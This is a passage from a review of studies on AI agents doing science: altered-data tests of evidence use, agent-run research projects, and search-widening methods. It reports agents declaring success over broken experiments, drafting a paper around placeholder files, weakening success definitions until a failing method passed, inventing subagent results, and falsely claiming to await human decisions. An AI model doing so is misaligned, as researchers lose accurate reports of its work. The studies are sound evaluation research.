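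The same construction works for any transcript and any answer. An answer depends on the evidence if the agent would have answered differently given different evidence, and a single run contains no information about what the agent would have done in that case.

This proof shows only what is logically possible. It does not show that agents of the second kind are common, and a transcript can still make one explanation more likely than the other. But researchers cannot tell from high rates of good or bad patterns in a graph whether the data determined the answer. To find out, they have to run the same agent on altered data for which they know the right response.

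### Preserving, withdrawing and reversing the evidence

Zhang and Li did this with questions from BAISBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about published biological studies. Each question comes with single-cell data, which record how active each gene is in thousands of individual cells. A simple statistic could determine the answer from the data for 22 of the 193 questions. For four of those, the data did not support the official answer, which left 18.

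For each question, the researchers made three altered versions of the data:

- In the preserved version, they shuffled the order of cells and genes and renamed the samples, leaving the evidence intact.
- In the withdrawn version, they removed what the agent would need to identify the answer, for example by deleting a gene.
- In the reversed version, they made the data support a different option, for example by swapping the values of two genes.

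They chose the statistic for each question in advance and recalculated it on every altered file to confirm that the edit had worked. They also had to remove traces of the editing. During development, one agent had detected a swap by finding an old file name stored inside a compressed file.

Under the study's main measure, evidence-grounded accuracy, a correct answer counts only if the agent also passes two tests. When the evidence is withdrawn, the agent must change its answer or state that the data cannot support one. When the evidence is reversed, it must choose the newly supported option.

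| Agent | Correct with data | Correct without data | Followed reversed evidence | Evidence-grounded accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98% | 85% | 59% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 89% | 52% | 31% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87% | 74% | 72% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 100% | 81% | 65% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 94% | 80% | 63% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 in Biomni | 100% | not tested | 67% | 39% |

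Across the first three rows, the Claude agents averaged 95% accuracy with the data and 83% with only the question and some background. Their evidence-grounded accuracy averaged 41%.

Random variation does not explain the gap. When the edits preserved the evidence, the Claude agents gave the same answer 98% of the time, as often as when they ran twice on the original data. When the edits made the evidence point to a different option, they followed it in 61% of runs and kept the original answer in 30%.

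Claude Haiku 4.5 was the least accurate agent but had the highest evidence-grounded accuracy. Part of its lead came from changing its answer after the evidence was withdrawn without saying that anything was missing, which may reflect inconsistency. Under a stricter measure that requires the agent to say that something is missing, every agent scored between 17% and 28%. More accurate agents appeared to depend less on the data, but with so few agents this could be due to chance.

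Claude Sonnet 5 appears twice in the table because it ran both in Claude Code, a general coding scaffold, and in Biomni, a scaffold for biomedical research. It did somewhat better in Biomni, but it ran only once on each question there, so the comparison is rough.

### The missing gene

One question is which of four genes served as a marker for endothelial cells, which line blood vessels, in a study of human hamstring tendons. The answer is PECAM1. In the withdrawn version, Zhang and Li deleted PECAM1 from the data. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote that "PECAM1 is not in the dataset's gene list" but still chose it as "the only option left", and the benchmark scored the answer as correct.

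All 16 runs, across every agent, chose PECAM1 even after the researchers deleted it from the data, and only the three runs by Claude Haiku 4.5 reported that the data could not support an answer. The researchers also swapped the values of PECAM1 and PAX7, one of the other options, so that the data pointed to PAX7. Eleven of the 16 runs still chose PECAM1.

Agents keep credit without the evidence partly because the question format gives them no way to decline. Across all 18 questions, the Claude agents kept 77% of their credit after the researchers withdrew the evidence. When the researchers added the option "The provided data are insufficient to determine the answer", the figure fell to 31%. Agents chose the new option in 57% of those runs and never chose it when the evidence was intact. Many agents had therefore recognised that the evidence was missing but could not say so in the original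 format.

Choosing the only option left can also be a reasonable use of data. If the measurements rule out three of the four genes, they are evidence for the fourth, even if nobody measured it. Evidence-grounded accuracy does not count answers reached this way unless the agent also says the evidence is insufficient. About a fifth of the correct answers fitted this pattern, although an agent can also eliminate options from memory.

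A more basic objection to reversing evidence is that an agent can be right to reject it. Under Bayes' rule, a strong prior can outweigh a surprising result, and most biologists who saw a textbook marker in the wrong cells would suspect a labelling error. In one reversed dataset, RHO, the gene for the light-sensitive pigment in the eye's rod cells, appeared to be far more active in cone cells. Claude Sonnet 5 concluded that the column "looks mis-annotated" and answered "from known biology, not from the RHO data". The column was wrong because Zhang and Li had moved the values. The agent inferred correctly and disclosed what it had done, yet the test counts its answer as ungrounded.

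Zhang and Li reply that most runs that kept the original answer never mentioned a conflict, so they were not openly weighing the data against established knowledge. They also point to altered results that looked biologically ordinary, such as a change in the proportions of different cell types. Nobody has strong grounds for rejecting a result like that, yet agents followed the reversal only slightly more often in these cases, in 67% of runs.

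These replies justify concern about many of the runs, but they do not justify treating 41% as the share of answers that came from sound reasoning. The figure is stronger evidence about the benchmark. A score of 95% is weak evidence that an agent can analyse data if the same agents score 83% without any data.

Having a language model grade the analysis did not solve the problem. Zhang and Li gave Claude Opus 5.5 each run's transcript and the official answer, without revealing that they might have edited the data. When it compared a run that followed reversed evidence with one that ignored it, it scored the first higher only about 12% of the time (counting ties as half). An extra instruction to mark down answers that the agent's own analysis did not support raised this to about 83%. The transcripts contained much of the relevant information, but before that instruction the grader had been checking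 for agreement with the official answer.

### Hiding the gene names

An agent might keep its original answer after the data are altered because it relies on prior knowledge, or because it cannot analyse the data well enough to detect the change. To separate these explanations, Zhang and Li took ten questions about genes and replaced every gene name with a meaningless code in the data and the questions. The measurements stayed the same, but the agent could no longer use prior knowledge of which genes mark which cells.

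| Claude agents on ten gene questions | Real names | Hidden names |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without data | 87% | 27% |
| Correct with data | 94% | 91% |
| Followed reversed evidence | 58% | 93% |
| Evidence-grounded accuracy | 39% | 69% |

Accuracy without data fell almost to the 25% expected from guessing, while accuracy with data barely changed, so the agents could do the analysis. Once they had no familiar answer to rely on, they followed the reversed evidence in nearly every run. The GPT agents changed in the same way.

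This is good evidence that prior knowledge was competing with the data. It does not show that the agents were wrong to use that knowledge, since even an agent that weighs evidence perfectly should follow the data more often when it has no prior reason to doubt them. Hiding the names also removes other clues to meaning, so prior knowledge may not be the whole explanation. An earlier comparison gives some reason for caution too, because agents followed reversed evidence about as often on questions they could answer without data (62%) as on questions they could not (57%). Competition from prior knowledge might have been expected to produce a difference.

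Hiding the names helped less when the evidence was withdrawn. The agents still received 52% of the credit, down from 79%. They often checked the three remaining genes, found that none fitted, and chose the one they could not find.

Zhang and Li also used four problems from GeneBench-Pro, a benchmark with artificial genetic data and no familiar answers to recall. The Claude agents' answers changed in line with the reversed data 53% of the time, about as often as repeated runs on unchanged data agreed with each other (47%). One problem asked for the difference in the strength of a DNA loop between two groups. The true difference was 2.40, and swapping the groups changed it to −2.40. Claude Opus 5.5's estimate changed from 1.87 to −1.87, exactly following the reversal, but it scored zero both times because its estimates were too far from the true values.

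In all these tests, the agent received a finished dataset, so the tests show how agents interpret evidence but not whether they would choose experiments that could prove them wrong. The tests also provide little evidence about stopping too soon. The Claude agents' median run took 30 seconds of the allowed 40 minutes, but most of the questions were easy enough that a short analysis could be sufficient.

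### A familiar law and the agent's own fit

Prior knowledge can also compete with data in physics. In Chauhan's benchmark, Synthetic Universes, an agent based on Claude Code receives a table of observations and has to report the law that produced them. The variables have neutral names, so nothing in the task identifies it as a problem about gravity or springs. A program tests the reported law on later observations and on a new starting situation, and a separate check determines whether the law has the right form.

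One of the altered laws concerns drag, the force that slows a moving object. Drag is proportional to speed in the familiar law, and to speed raised to the power of 1.6 in the altered one. One agent fitted the exponent to its data and got about 1.54, but then reported the familiar linear law, citing its simplicity.

The linear law still passed the prediction test, with errors of 0.023 and 0.084 against a limit of 0.10. All five runs with altered drag passed that test, so grading on predictions alone would have counted them all as successes, but only one recovered the altered law.

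Preferring a simpler law can be reasonable. A formula with an adjustable exponent will fit any data at least as well as one with a fixed exponent, so a slightly better fit is only weak evidence against the simpler law. Chauhan planned to check whether the observations favoured the altered law after allowing for its extra flexibility, but had not finished, so it is unclear how strong the evidence against the linear law was. The agent could still have reported the exponent as uncertain instead of choosing the familiar value.

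In four of the five runs with altered gravity, the agent found an exponent close to the true value of 2.3 instead of returning to the familiar inverse-square law. In one of these runs, the agent noticed that the orbit's closest point to the centre was gradually shifting. An inverse-square force would make the object retrace the same ellipse, so the agent rejected an exponent of 2. Only one of the five runs passed the prediction test, possibly because small errors in the fitted constants built up over many orbits.

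The agents may have done better with gravity because the orbit visibly contradicted the familiar law, whereas linear drag predicted the data fairly well. The runs with an altered spring fit this explanation less neatly, because none of those five agents found the right law even though none of their laws predicted well.

Only 22 of Chauhan's 60 planned trials had been graded, 20 with altered laws and two with familiar ones. Two familiar-law trials are far too few for a comparison, so Chauhan draws no causal conclusion about whether prior knowledge made the agents fail. A further experiment of 40 trials was also incomplete. It was designed to give agents progressively better evidence for an altered law and measure how much they needed before they abandoned the familiar one.

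## Research projects carried out by agents and watched by people

In the altered-data experiments, researchers supplied the data and knew which answer it supported. An agent running its own research project has to gather the evidence itself and judge, perhaps over several days, whether it has answered the question. Detailed accounts of such projects can show how an early decision affects the rest of the work, but there are too few to estimate how often agents go wrong.

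### Two questions from unpublished papers

Kirgis and colleagues call their method a shadow evaluation. They took one research question from each of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but were not yet public, so an agent could not look up the answers. The agent wrote a paper on each question, and an author of the original paper, who already knew the problem in depth, graded it as a conference reviewer would.

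The first question was whether researchers could break down a language model's persona, a fairly stable style of behaviour, into traits and control each trait by changing the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. The second was about TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data. Its accuracy can fall without warning when new data differ from its examples. The agent had to design an alarm that would go off when accuracy fell but stay silent when the data changed harmlessly.

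Both agents used Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, a general-purpose scaffold. They could search the web, rent processors, start subagents (helper agents with their own instructions), and check at any time how much money and time they had left. The six days were an original limit of 120 hours plus a 24-hour extension.

David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute gave the personas paper 2 out of 6, a reject. Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto gave the TabPFN paper 1 out of 6, a strong reject. Both reviewers thought the agents had started with reasonable hypotheses, similar to their own early ideas, but the agents went wrong in what they did with those hypotheses.

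### Settled within a day

The personas agent planned to compare three methods during about 42 hours of exploration. It tried the first, saw some basic positive results, ignored the other two and stopped exploring after five hours.

This agent, described earlier, dropped its planned positive finding and tested a rival method only after a bad review. It had hoped to show that traits would carry over to behaviours it had not trained. The rival method, activation steering, alters a model's internal signals while the model runs. Given the same training budget, activation steering did well enough to overturn the agent's main claim. The background notes supplied with the research question had mentioned activation steering, so the agent could have made this comparison much sooner.

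The TabPFN agent considered six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours, with more than 100 hours left. It had tested them mainly on artificial changes to the data. It then argued that the kind of detector it was looking for could not exist, and committed to a paper about this negative result about 40 hours earlier than planned.

Nguyen called this conclusion "a huge leap". He agreed from his own experience that the signals the agent had tested do not work. So the agent may have been right to drop each of them, but a few failures could not show that every other signal would fail too.

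According to Kirgis and colleagues, the agents always began with their most ambitious hypothesis. Because they rejected hypotheses on weak tests, they worked their way down to the least interesting one. For example, suppose a small test has a 30% chance of detecting a real effect, and an agent drops an idea after one failed test. The agent will discard 70% of its correct ideas. If it starts with three correct ideas, it will discard all three about a third of the time.

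### The exploration gate and the reviews

The researchers had seen agents commit too quickly in earlier dry runs, so they did not let an agent start writing its paper until it had explored for 48 hours or a subagent judged that it had explored enough.

This gate controlled when an agent could write, but an agent could still settle on an answer after five hours and spend the rest of the time supporting it. The exception also let a language model decide, although the gate existed because of poor judgement about when to stop. Early in their runs, the agents acknowledged the rules on exploration time, but they later ignored them. Kirgis and colleagues think the instructions lost influence as the scaffold condensed the agents' growing histories.

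After the dry runs, they also asked a stronger model, Claude Fable 5, to improve the scaffold. It made broad changes based on a single example, which is much the same mistake.

As a second safeguard, the agents could send each draft for review to a subagent that saw only the finished paper and a NeurIPS review form. Over fifteen rounds of revision, this reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, which made the papers more honest but did not strengthen the evidence.

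The reviews contained much of what the agents needed to know. The last review of the TabPFN paper included the objection that "a null over six hand-designed statistics does not establish no advantage", which was also Nguyen's main criticism. In the personas review, the subagent noticed, as Africa did, that the agent had hand-picked the traits. But these objections appeared among many minor ones, and the agents treated them all as similarly important. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient of their outside reviewing tools, which had recommended accepting early drafts.

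Overconfidence alone cannot explain why these agents stopped. The enzyme agent stopped because its line fitted the data, but the agents in the shadow evaluations submitted papers that their own reviewer had just rejected. One declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline. Nothing forced the agents to go back and choose a different approach after a rejection.

The reviewer's record does not prove good judgement, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have done equally well. The reviewer was also milder than the experts, usually returning a "weak reject".

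The assignment may have encouraged the negative results too, because it required a paper and did not let the agent report that it had failed to answer the question. Zhang and Li found a similar problem with multiple-choice questions, where many agents indicated that evidence was missing only when the researchers added an answer option for it.

### Unspent money, and a run that spent it all

The personas agent used just over a third of its $3,000 in model credit, and the TabPFN agent used about 40%. Leaving money unspent is not a fault in itself, but both papers meet the definition of premature submission because the graders could name experiments worth running. Nguyen wanted tests on more datasets with real changes, and Africa wanted a principled choice of traits.

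Kirgis and colleagues suspect that agents misjudge how much they can do in an hour. An agent can revise a paper hundreds of times in a few hours, but it learned about research from people, who cannot work that fast.

To check whether OpenClaw was to blame, the researchers repeated the TabPFN project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold. This time, whenever the agent stopped with budget left, another copy of the model reviewed its draft and a program then restarted the agent. The agent spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, leaving nearly 100 hours unused. It used most of the money to try one hypothesis after another, and began larger tests of a promising candidate only when little was left. Its experiments were again too small, and it made no original contribution.

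Keeping the agent working therefore prevented one form of early stopping but did not lead to an adequate test. The new run improved in one respect, because the agent found and used a dataset with real changes. However, the researchers changed the model, the scaffold and the stopping rule together, so the comparison cannot separate their effects.

A bug in OpenClaw had forced the scaffold to reset the TabPFN agent's session 14 times and the personas agent's five times, with some loss of context each time. Yet the two projects failed in similar ways, as did the run in Codex, so a fault in OpenClaw is less likely to be the main explanation.

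The agents were better at checking individual results. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking, although seven of the eleven collaborators who answered a survey question beforehand had expected selective reporting or similar abuses. Subagents invented or misreported results five times, and the main agent caught every case. When a second model seemed to reverse the TabPFN agent's negative finding, the agent checked the statistics and found an error. The personas agent reported the comparison that overturned its headline claim. Neither agent tried to protect its conclusion regardless of the evidence, but neither reconsidered the approach it had chosen on the first day.

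### Creativity, judgement or lock-in

The study's coauthors disagree about why this happened. The paper attributes it to a lack of creative problem solving, because the agents needed new ideas once their first ones had failed. Some coauthors attribute it instead to poor reasoning, and others to epistemic lock-in, meaning that the agents could not abandon a conclusion they had already reached, even after useful feedback.

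These explanations predict different things. If the agents lacked ideas, a list of untried approaches should help them. If they were locked into their earlier approaches, a fresh agent with the same evidence but no history should do better. If they misjudged how much evidence a good paper needs, a clearer standard should help. The shadow evaluations tested none of these predictions. The agents could have started subagents with no knowledge of the failed approaches, but they rarely used them to start over.

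The interpretation also depends on who reads the logs. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, acknowledge that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively. They recruited collaborators with other views and want "adversarial collaborators" on the core team in future. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the problem.

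The evidence comes from five runs: the two main ones, the Codex run, and two dry runs on the same questions with Opus 4.8's reasoning switched off. All five had similar failures, so bad luck is an unlikely explanation. But two questions are too few to estimate how often agents would fail on others. None of the runs used models as recent as Claude Opus 5 or GPT-6-Astra, which LongChang tested.

### Success declared over a broken experiment

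In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) describe their own four attempts to have agents take a machine-learning project from idea to paper. Three of the four projects failed. Six agents based on Gemini 2.5 Pro handled tasks including proposing hypotheses and evaluating results, while Claude Code ran the experiments and wrote the papers.

One of the failed projects was meant to combine a learned simulation of an environment with tree search, which looks ahead through possible sequences of actions. After an hour, training had completed less than 1% of its steps. The agent replaced the tree search with a simpler standard method, so it no longer tested the original idea. The new method and the baseline then both avoided every disaster in a simple grid game, which was too easy to reveal any difference between them, much as measuring at 2.5 could not distinguish the enzyme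 agent's line from the true curve.

In another project, the agent mistakenly gave its baseline a reward of zero at every step, so part of the system had nothing to learn from. The baseline performed 95% below published results, but the agent went ahead with the comparison, in which any advantage for the new method would have been meaningless.

Trehan and Chopra say that agents repeatedly reported success despite obvious failures. They traced this to agents judging results by the experiment stage's summary reports, which emphasised positive signs, instead of by the raw logs. An optimistic reading at one stage could therefore become the evidence for the next.

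The evaluating agent sometimes avoided this mistake. It noticed that the tree search had disappeared and that the grid game could not test the hypothesis, and it judged the experiment with the broken baseline invalid. Trehan and Chopra suspect that agents are too optimistic because their training rewards them for being agreeable, but did not test this.

Their account gives less information about when agents give up, because people ended most of the failed experiments. It also cannot show how common any failure is, since the researchers ran each project only once or twice and changed the system as they went.

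In the fourth project, an agent revised its ideas well. The project began with a method for detecting jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. The method gives a model the same prompt several times and measures how much the answers differ in meaning. The idea was that a jailbreak would create a conflict in the model and make its answers inconsistent. When the first test failed, the agent responsible for revisions changed the research question to why the method fails.

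The system then generated seven new hypotheses and compared the method with simpler detectors, using two families of models and two sets of prompts. It found that well-trained models tend to refuse in nearly the same words every time, so the method detects nothing suspicious. This consistency accounted for 73% to 97% of the jailbreaks the method missed.

Both the TabPFN agent and the jailbreak project turned to a negative result after their first ideas failed, but only the jailbreak project looked for the cause of the failure and limited its conclusion to the version of the method it had tested. Agents4Science, a conference for papers with AI systems as first authors, accepted the paper. Three AI reviewers and one human reviewed it, and the human rated it a borderline accept, so this was an easier test than the shadow evaluations. People also had to point out faulty outputs and tone down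 the draft.

### Writing as a way to stop

Sun, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *AGON*, describe a larger system that they used to run projects in more than ten fields. Its experiments repeat a cycle in which one agent plans and interprets, another writes and runs the code, and a third audits the work. A separate dispatcher agent decides what happens next.

The system often dropped an idea after a single negative result. Sun and colleagues object that first experiments almost never work, usually because of a subtle bug. Suppose an idea has a 50% chance of being right, and 80% of first experiments contain a bug that hides any effect. A correct idea will then give a negative result at least 80% of the time, and a wrong idea will always give one. By Bayes' rule, the idea still has about a 44% chance of being right after one negative result, so it is sensible to look for a bug before dropping the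 idea.

After repeated failures, the dispatcher also shifted from choosing the next experiment to deciding whether to continue at all. Sometimes the system reported that it was waiting for a human decision when it already had everything it needed, wasting an entire night of computing time.

At other times, the system declared a project ready to write up, but people who checked found that it had not finished the key experiments or met the numerical targets they had set. This failure is harder to notice than giving up, because a new draft looks like progress.

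Sun and colleagues describe these as failures of motivation, and interpret "we can write the paper now" as a wish to stop experimenting. The records show when the system stopped, but not that it wanted to. A dispatcher that reads a long history of failures may simply infer that the next attempt will fail too. That inference would be reasonable if the failures were informative, but wrong if one bug caused them all.

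The system also explained away bad results. A bug in one search algorithm had reversed the reward, so the program kept pursuing its worst option. When asked why performance was poor, the system gave a plausible explanation based on how the algorithm balances exploration, but never checked the reward values. In other cases, the system weakened the definition of success until a failing method passed.

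The paper's most detailed example is a project on choosing between ready-made robot-control models. People had required six measures to reach statistical significance before writing could begin. The auditing agent approved the results after checking that the right folders and the right number of files existed. More than thirty of the files contained only placeholders, and the system drafted a paper about results that did not exist. When the researchers later gave the same files to a single model and asked it to decide what to do next, it opened them and found the problem at once.

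The same project shows that an agent that gives up too easily on a new idea can also persist too long with a familiar one. The agent kept training on one set of input features although the results were mediocre. People told it to compare other kinds of data, but it put this off twice. The comparison later became one of the paper's main contributions.

These details need some caution because Agon wrote the paper's two case studies. The main text, which is not labeled as written by Agon, confirms that the system drafted a paper around invalid result files. Sun and colleagues also contradict themselves about how serious premature abandonment is. One table lists it as visible and fixable by adding a review loop, while another lists it among failures that no agent in the system can detect or correct.

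### Making agents stay with a question

In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave six agents a shared research question in *Station*, a simulated research community. The agents, based on three different models, choose their own directions, run experiments, and read and publish papers in a common archive. They have to keep working for the whole run, which lasts 300 ticks. In each tick, every agent receives an update and responds once.

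Two rules discourage agents from giving up early. Each agent must propose a direction and stay with it for at least 60 ticks, and a supervising agent rejects almost every request to change sooner. If an experiment fails, the supervisor tells the agent to find the bug or try another version. Every 50 ticks, each agent must also have GPT-5.5 write an assessment of its work from an outside expert's point of view.

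Du and Chung took the questions from three published papers, withheld the findings and turned off web access. They divided each paper's main results into 10 to 12 findings and counted how many the final reports recovered with supporting evidence. For comparison, they ran Codex Multiagent-v2, in which one agent delegates work to others, and AI Scientist-v2, which plans its experiments centrally. All the systems had a similar amount of experiment time. AI Scientist-v2 ran with three different models, so the table gives its results as a range.

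| Subject of the paper | Station | Codex Multiagent-v2 | AI Scientist-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning in a game-playing network | 75.8% | 6.1% | 6.1–19.2% |
| Simple structure in language-model outputs | 70.4% | 33.3% | 32.4–37.0% |
| Memory in recurrent networks | 41.9% | 6.7% | 0.0–11.1% |
| Average | 62.7% | 15.4% | 14.4–20.6% |

In the planning task, the agents studied a network that plays a box-pushing puzzle and looked for signs that it plans ahead. The records suggest that early on, the comparison systems chose unsuitable features to look for, which held back their later experiments. Station's agents were more likely to build on what they had found.

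Du and Chung then removed both rules and ran this task three more times. The share of findings recovered fell from 75.8% to 57.9%. The drop was largest for experiments that altered the network's internal signals to change its plan, which agents could attempt only after identifying those signals. This is some of the best evidence that persistence helps, but it comes from three runs with the rules and three without. Because Du and Chung removed both rules together, it is also unclear which one mattered.

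Even without the rules, Station recovered far more than the other systems, so most of its lead on this task must have come from something else, perhaps its mix of models or its shared archive. The agents spent longer on each project with the rules, an average of 67.0 ticks instead of 55.5, but the supervisor was there to enforce that.

The evidence for the self-assessments alone is weaker. After 71.7% of them, agents ran experiments that deepened or checked their current work, but the paper does not compare this with what they did at other times. An assessment clearly helped one agent, which had been studying how the network represents walls, a topic that has little to do with planning. After the assessment, it applied the same analysis to the boxes that the network moves.

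The questions that agents stayed with were not necessarily good ones. An author of the original planning paper rated 24 of the agents' proposals that did not overlap with the paper's findings, and gave three-quarters of them 1 or 2 out of 5. Many focused on minor details that would reveal little about how the network plans. In the memory task, agents often worked on improving performance, which they could track with a score, instead of explaining how the networks forget.

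The commitment rule applies to a direction, so an agent can still reject a hypothesis within it. But the three test questions all came from successful papers, so there was something to find, which favours persistence. On a question where most directions lead nowhere, the same rule would keep agents working on hopeless ones for at least 60 ticks.

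## Trials of methods that widen the search

Station's rules keep an agent on one direction, while other methods push agents away from ideas they have already worked on. Dual-Goal prompting did this with instructions alone, but newer methods also change how the agent chooses experiments, what the search rewards, or how much of its history the agent sees. Most of these methods change several things at once, so an agent may improve because it has a better tool or more computing time rather than because it considers more ideas.

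### Measuring where the proposed laws disagree

Mandve and Fernando tested a method called explore-then-commit on NewtonBench's altered laws of physics. It has five steps:

1. A program takes three to five opening measurements, changing one input at a time.
2. The program fits a power law to the data and shows the model the estimated exponents.
3. The model proposes between two and five laws.
4. The program drops the laws that fit badly and takes up to four measurements where the remaining ones disagree most. It then returns to step 2.
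5. After eight rounds, or once the model submits a draft, a fresh prompt asks for the final law. This prompt contains the measurements and any draft, but not the earlier conversation.

The 576 trials compared ordinary agents with three versions of the method, each with and without a code interpreter. Two versions calculated disagreement in different ways. The third, a control, picked its measurements at random. The table shows the results with an interpreter on laws of medium difficulty, combining the two disagreement versions. The error is on a logarithmic scale, where 0.15 means large values are typically off by about 15%, and 2.5 means they are off by a factor of about 12.

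| Model | How the agent chose measurements | Correct laws | Average error | Measurements per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | Freely | 4 of 24 | 2.51 | 22.5 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | By disagreement | 20 of 48 | 0.17 | 8.3 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | At random | 9 of 24 | 0.26 | 9.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | Freely | 9 of 24 | 0.63 | 43.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | By disagreement | 20 of 48 | 0.12 | 8.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | At random | 11 of 24 | 0.21 | 9.2 |

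The method used far fewer measurements and made much better predictions. It also found more correct laws, but the gain was small for GPT-4.1 and came from only two of the 12 families of law. Choosing measurements at random led to about as many correct laws as choosing them by disagreement, though with somewhat larger errors.

This is a weak test of choosing by disagreement. Each run began with an average of almost four measurements, so the program chose only about five more, little more than one batch. Two rules that differ only in how they pick five points are unlikely to produce very different results.

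Mandve and Fernando acknowledge that they can't credit any single part of the method. The ordinary agents could request as many measurements as they liked in each round, while the new method allowed at most four, so part of the saving comes from this limit. Only the new method supplied the power-law fit, which can reveal much of the answer. In the earlier heat example, four noise-free opening measurements and this fit would have given the agent the exponent 2.5 directly. The fresh prompt may have helped too, although it included an instruction to keep the draft unless the data contradicted it. Separating these effects would require testing an ordinary agent with the same limit on measurements, and versions of the method without the fit or the fresh prompt.

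### Rewarding results that change the model's mind

An agent that looks for surprising results should be less likely to protect its first guess. *AutoDiscovery* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built on this principle. The system receives a dataset but no research question, then proposes hypotheses and tests them by writing and running code. Its search favours hypotheses whose results change the model's beliefs.

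To measure a change in belief, the system asks the model many times whether a hypothesis is true, before and after showing it the result. Suppose the model answers "true" 24 times out of 30 before the test and three times out of 30 afterwards. The system represents the first set of answers as a probability distribution, Beta(25, 7), which has a mean of 0.78. Adding the second set gives Beta(28, 34), with a mean of 0.45. Bayesian surprise is the distance between the two distributions:

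surprise = D_KL(P(θ | result) ‖ P(θ))

Here θ is the model's degree of belief in the hypothesis, and D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one distribution differs from another. The system counts a surprise only if the mean crosses 0.5, as it does in this example.

The search builds a tree in which each new hypothesis grows out of earlier ones. To decide where to add the next hypothesis, the system gives each branch a score:

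score = surprises ÷ visits + C × √(2 ln(visits to the parent) ÷ visits)

The first term favours branches that have often produced surprises, and the second, weighted by the constant C, favours branches the search has seldom visited. The system then tests the new hypothesis and updates the counts along its branch.

With GPT-4o and a budget of 500 hypotheses per dataset, this search found 5% to 29% more surprises than simpler strategies across 21 datasets. With the reasoning model o4-mini, it did no better than a greedy search, which leaves out the second term. Agarwal and colleagues suspect that o4-mini proposes fewer duplicates, so a formula that spreads the search out helps it less.

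### Whose surprise counts

The reward depends on the model's own beliefs, so the search could fill up with findings that would not surprise people. Agarwal and colleagues asked people with master's degrees or doctorates in technical subjects to rate the hypotheses. Of the hypotheses that the search scored as surprising, 67% also surprised the raters. The figure was 11% when the search instead rewarded hypotheses that the model labeled surprising when prompted directly.

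The 67% figure supports measuring a change in the model's belief instead of asking the model for an opinion. It does not show how many findings the search missed that would have surprised people, or whether the findings it made were true. A chance pattern or a bug can shift the model's belief as easily as a real effect can, and a system that tests 500 hypotheses on one dataset will find some chance patterns. Annotators judged about 98% of 175 experiments on one dataset to be valid and correctly coded, which makes bugs a less likely explanation but does not rule out chance.

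A false belief in the model can also make the search miss a discovery. If a weak test appears to support the belief, the system records no surprise and becomes less likely to explore that branch further.

The model's stated beliefs are not very stable either. In one check, GPT-4o's average belief that health strongly predicts lifespan was 0.96. After the model read 25 facts in favour and 25 against, the average fell to 0.51, as if the earlier belief had no influence. Combining the two sets of answers with the system's formula gave 0.74. Even that is too low if the facts on both sides were equally strong, because the belief should then have stayed at 0.96. Zhang and Li found the reverse with familiar genes, where agents often relied on prior knowledge despite contrary data.

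### When a surprise is no longer new

The original system asked the model for its prior belief about each hypothesis without accounting for earlier discoveries, so a variation on an old finding could count as a new surprise. Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery*, asked experts to review some of these surprises. The experts thought earlier discoveries already gave useful evidence about the answer for 13 of 44 surprises in neuroscience and 8 of 32 in social science.

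The follow-up system shows the model the 25 most similar earlier hypotheses, with their results, before asking what it believes. In runs of 200 hypotheses, this lowered the average number of surprises from 85 to 53. The extra evidence sometimes misled the model, creating new surprises equal to 16% of the original number.

Rewarding only these updated surprises barely changed how many of them the search found. The researchers then changed how the system picks its next hypothesis. It skips any hypothesis whose probability shifts by more than 0.2 when the model sees the earlier results, because those results probably already imply the answer. It then picks the remaining hypothesis that is least similar to past ones. It also removes duplicates during the search instead of at the end.

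Together, these changes produced about 41 more updated surprises per 500 hypotheses than the original search, a 31% increase. Removing duplicates accounted for about half the gain. The other half is fairly good evidence for a wider search, since both systems tested the same number of hypotheses. However, the same model judged surprise during the search and in the evaluation, so the result doesn't show that the extra findings would interest a scientist. Agarwal and colleagues warn that the filter may discard hypotheses that deserve another test with stronger evidence.

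### Clearing the agent's history

An agent's own reasoning can keep it close to its first idea, because everything it has written remains in its context, the text the model reads before each response. *AgentDiscover* (Farahbakhsh, Sela et al., 2026) tested a system that clears this context. A coding agent writes programs to solve a problem, and an evaluator scores each one. A database stores every program, the ideas behind it, its score and any lessons. When the agent judges that it has stalled, or when its long context becomes too expensive, it records a lesson and stops. A new agent then takes over with an empty context but the same database and tools.

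Across the study's experiments, a reset after more than five programs without improvement raised the chance and average size of an improvement. In one run, every improvement came just after a reset. But the agents chose when to reset, partly by judging whether they had stalled, so the searches with and without a reset may have differed in other ways. A new agent also begins by reading the database, and that review might help even an agent that kept its old context.

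Agents can search the database to find ideas that nobody has tested. In one run on a mathematics problem, an agent searched the lessons from past sessions for the names of algorithms and found several that earlier agents had recommended but none had tried. On another problem, where one family of solutions held all the top places, an agent searched for the best solution outside that family.

Farahbakhsh and colleagues ran a better-controlled test of an optional second agent, which reads the transcripts of past sessions and writes advice on how to search. They copied five runs at three points each to make 15 pairs with identical histories, and gave the advice to only one run in each pair. The new agent beat the previous best score within its first two programs in 73% of cases with advice and 33% without. After two more sessions, the advised run was ahead in ten pairs, tied in two and behind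 in three.

However, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the advice, while the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 did the searching. Some of the gain may have come from the stronger model's knowledge, as in the fine-tuning experiments with the number puzzle. A fairer test would have Haiku write its own advice.

### Sliding back into parameter sweeps

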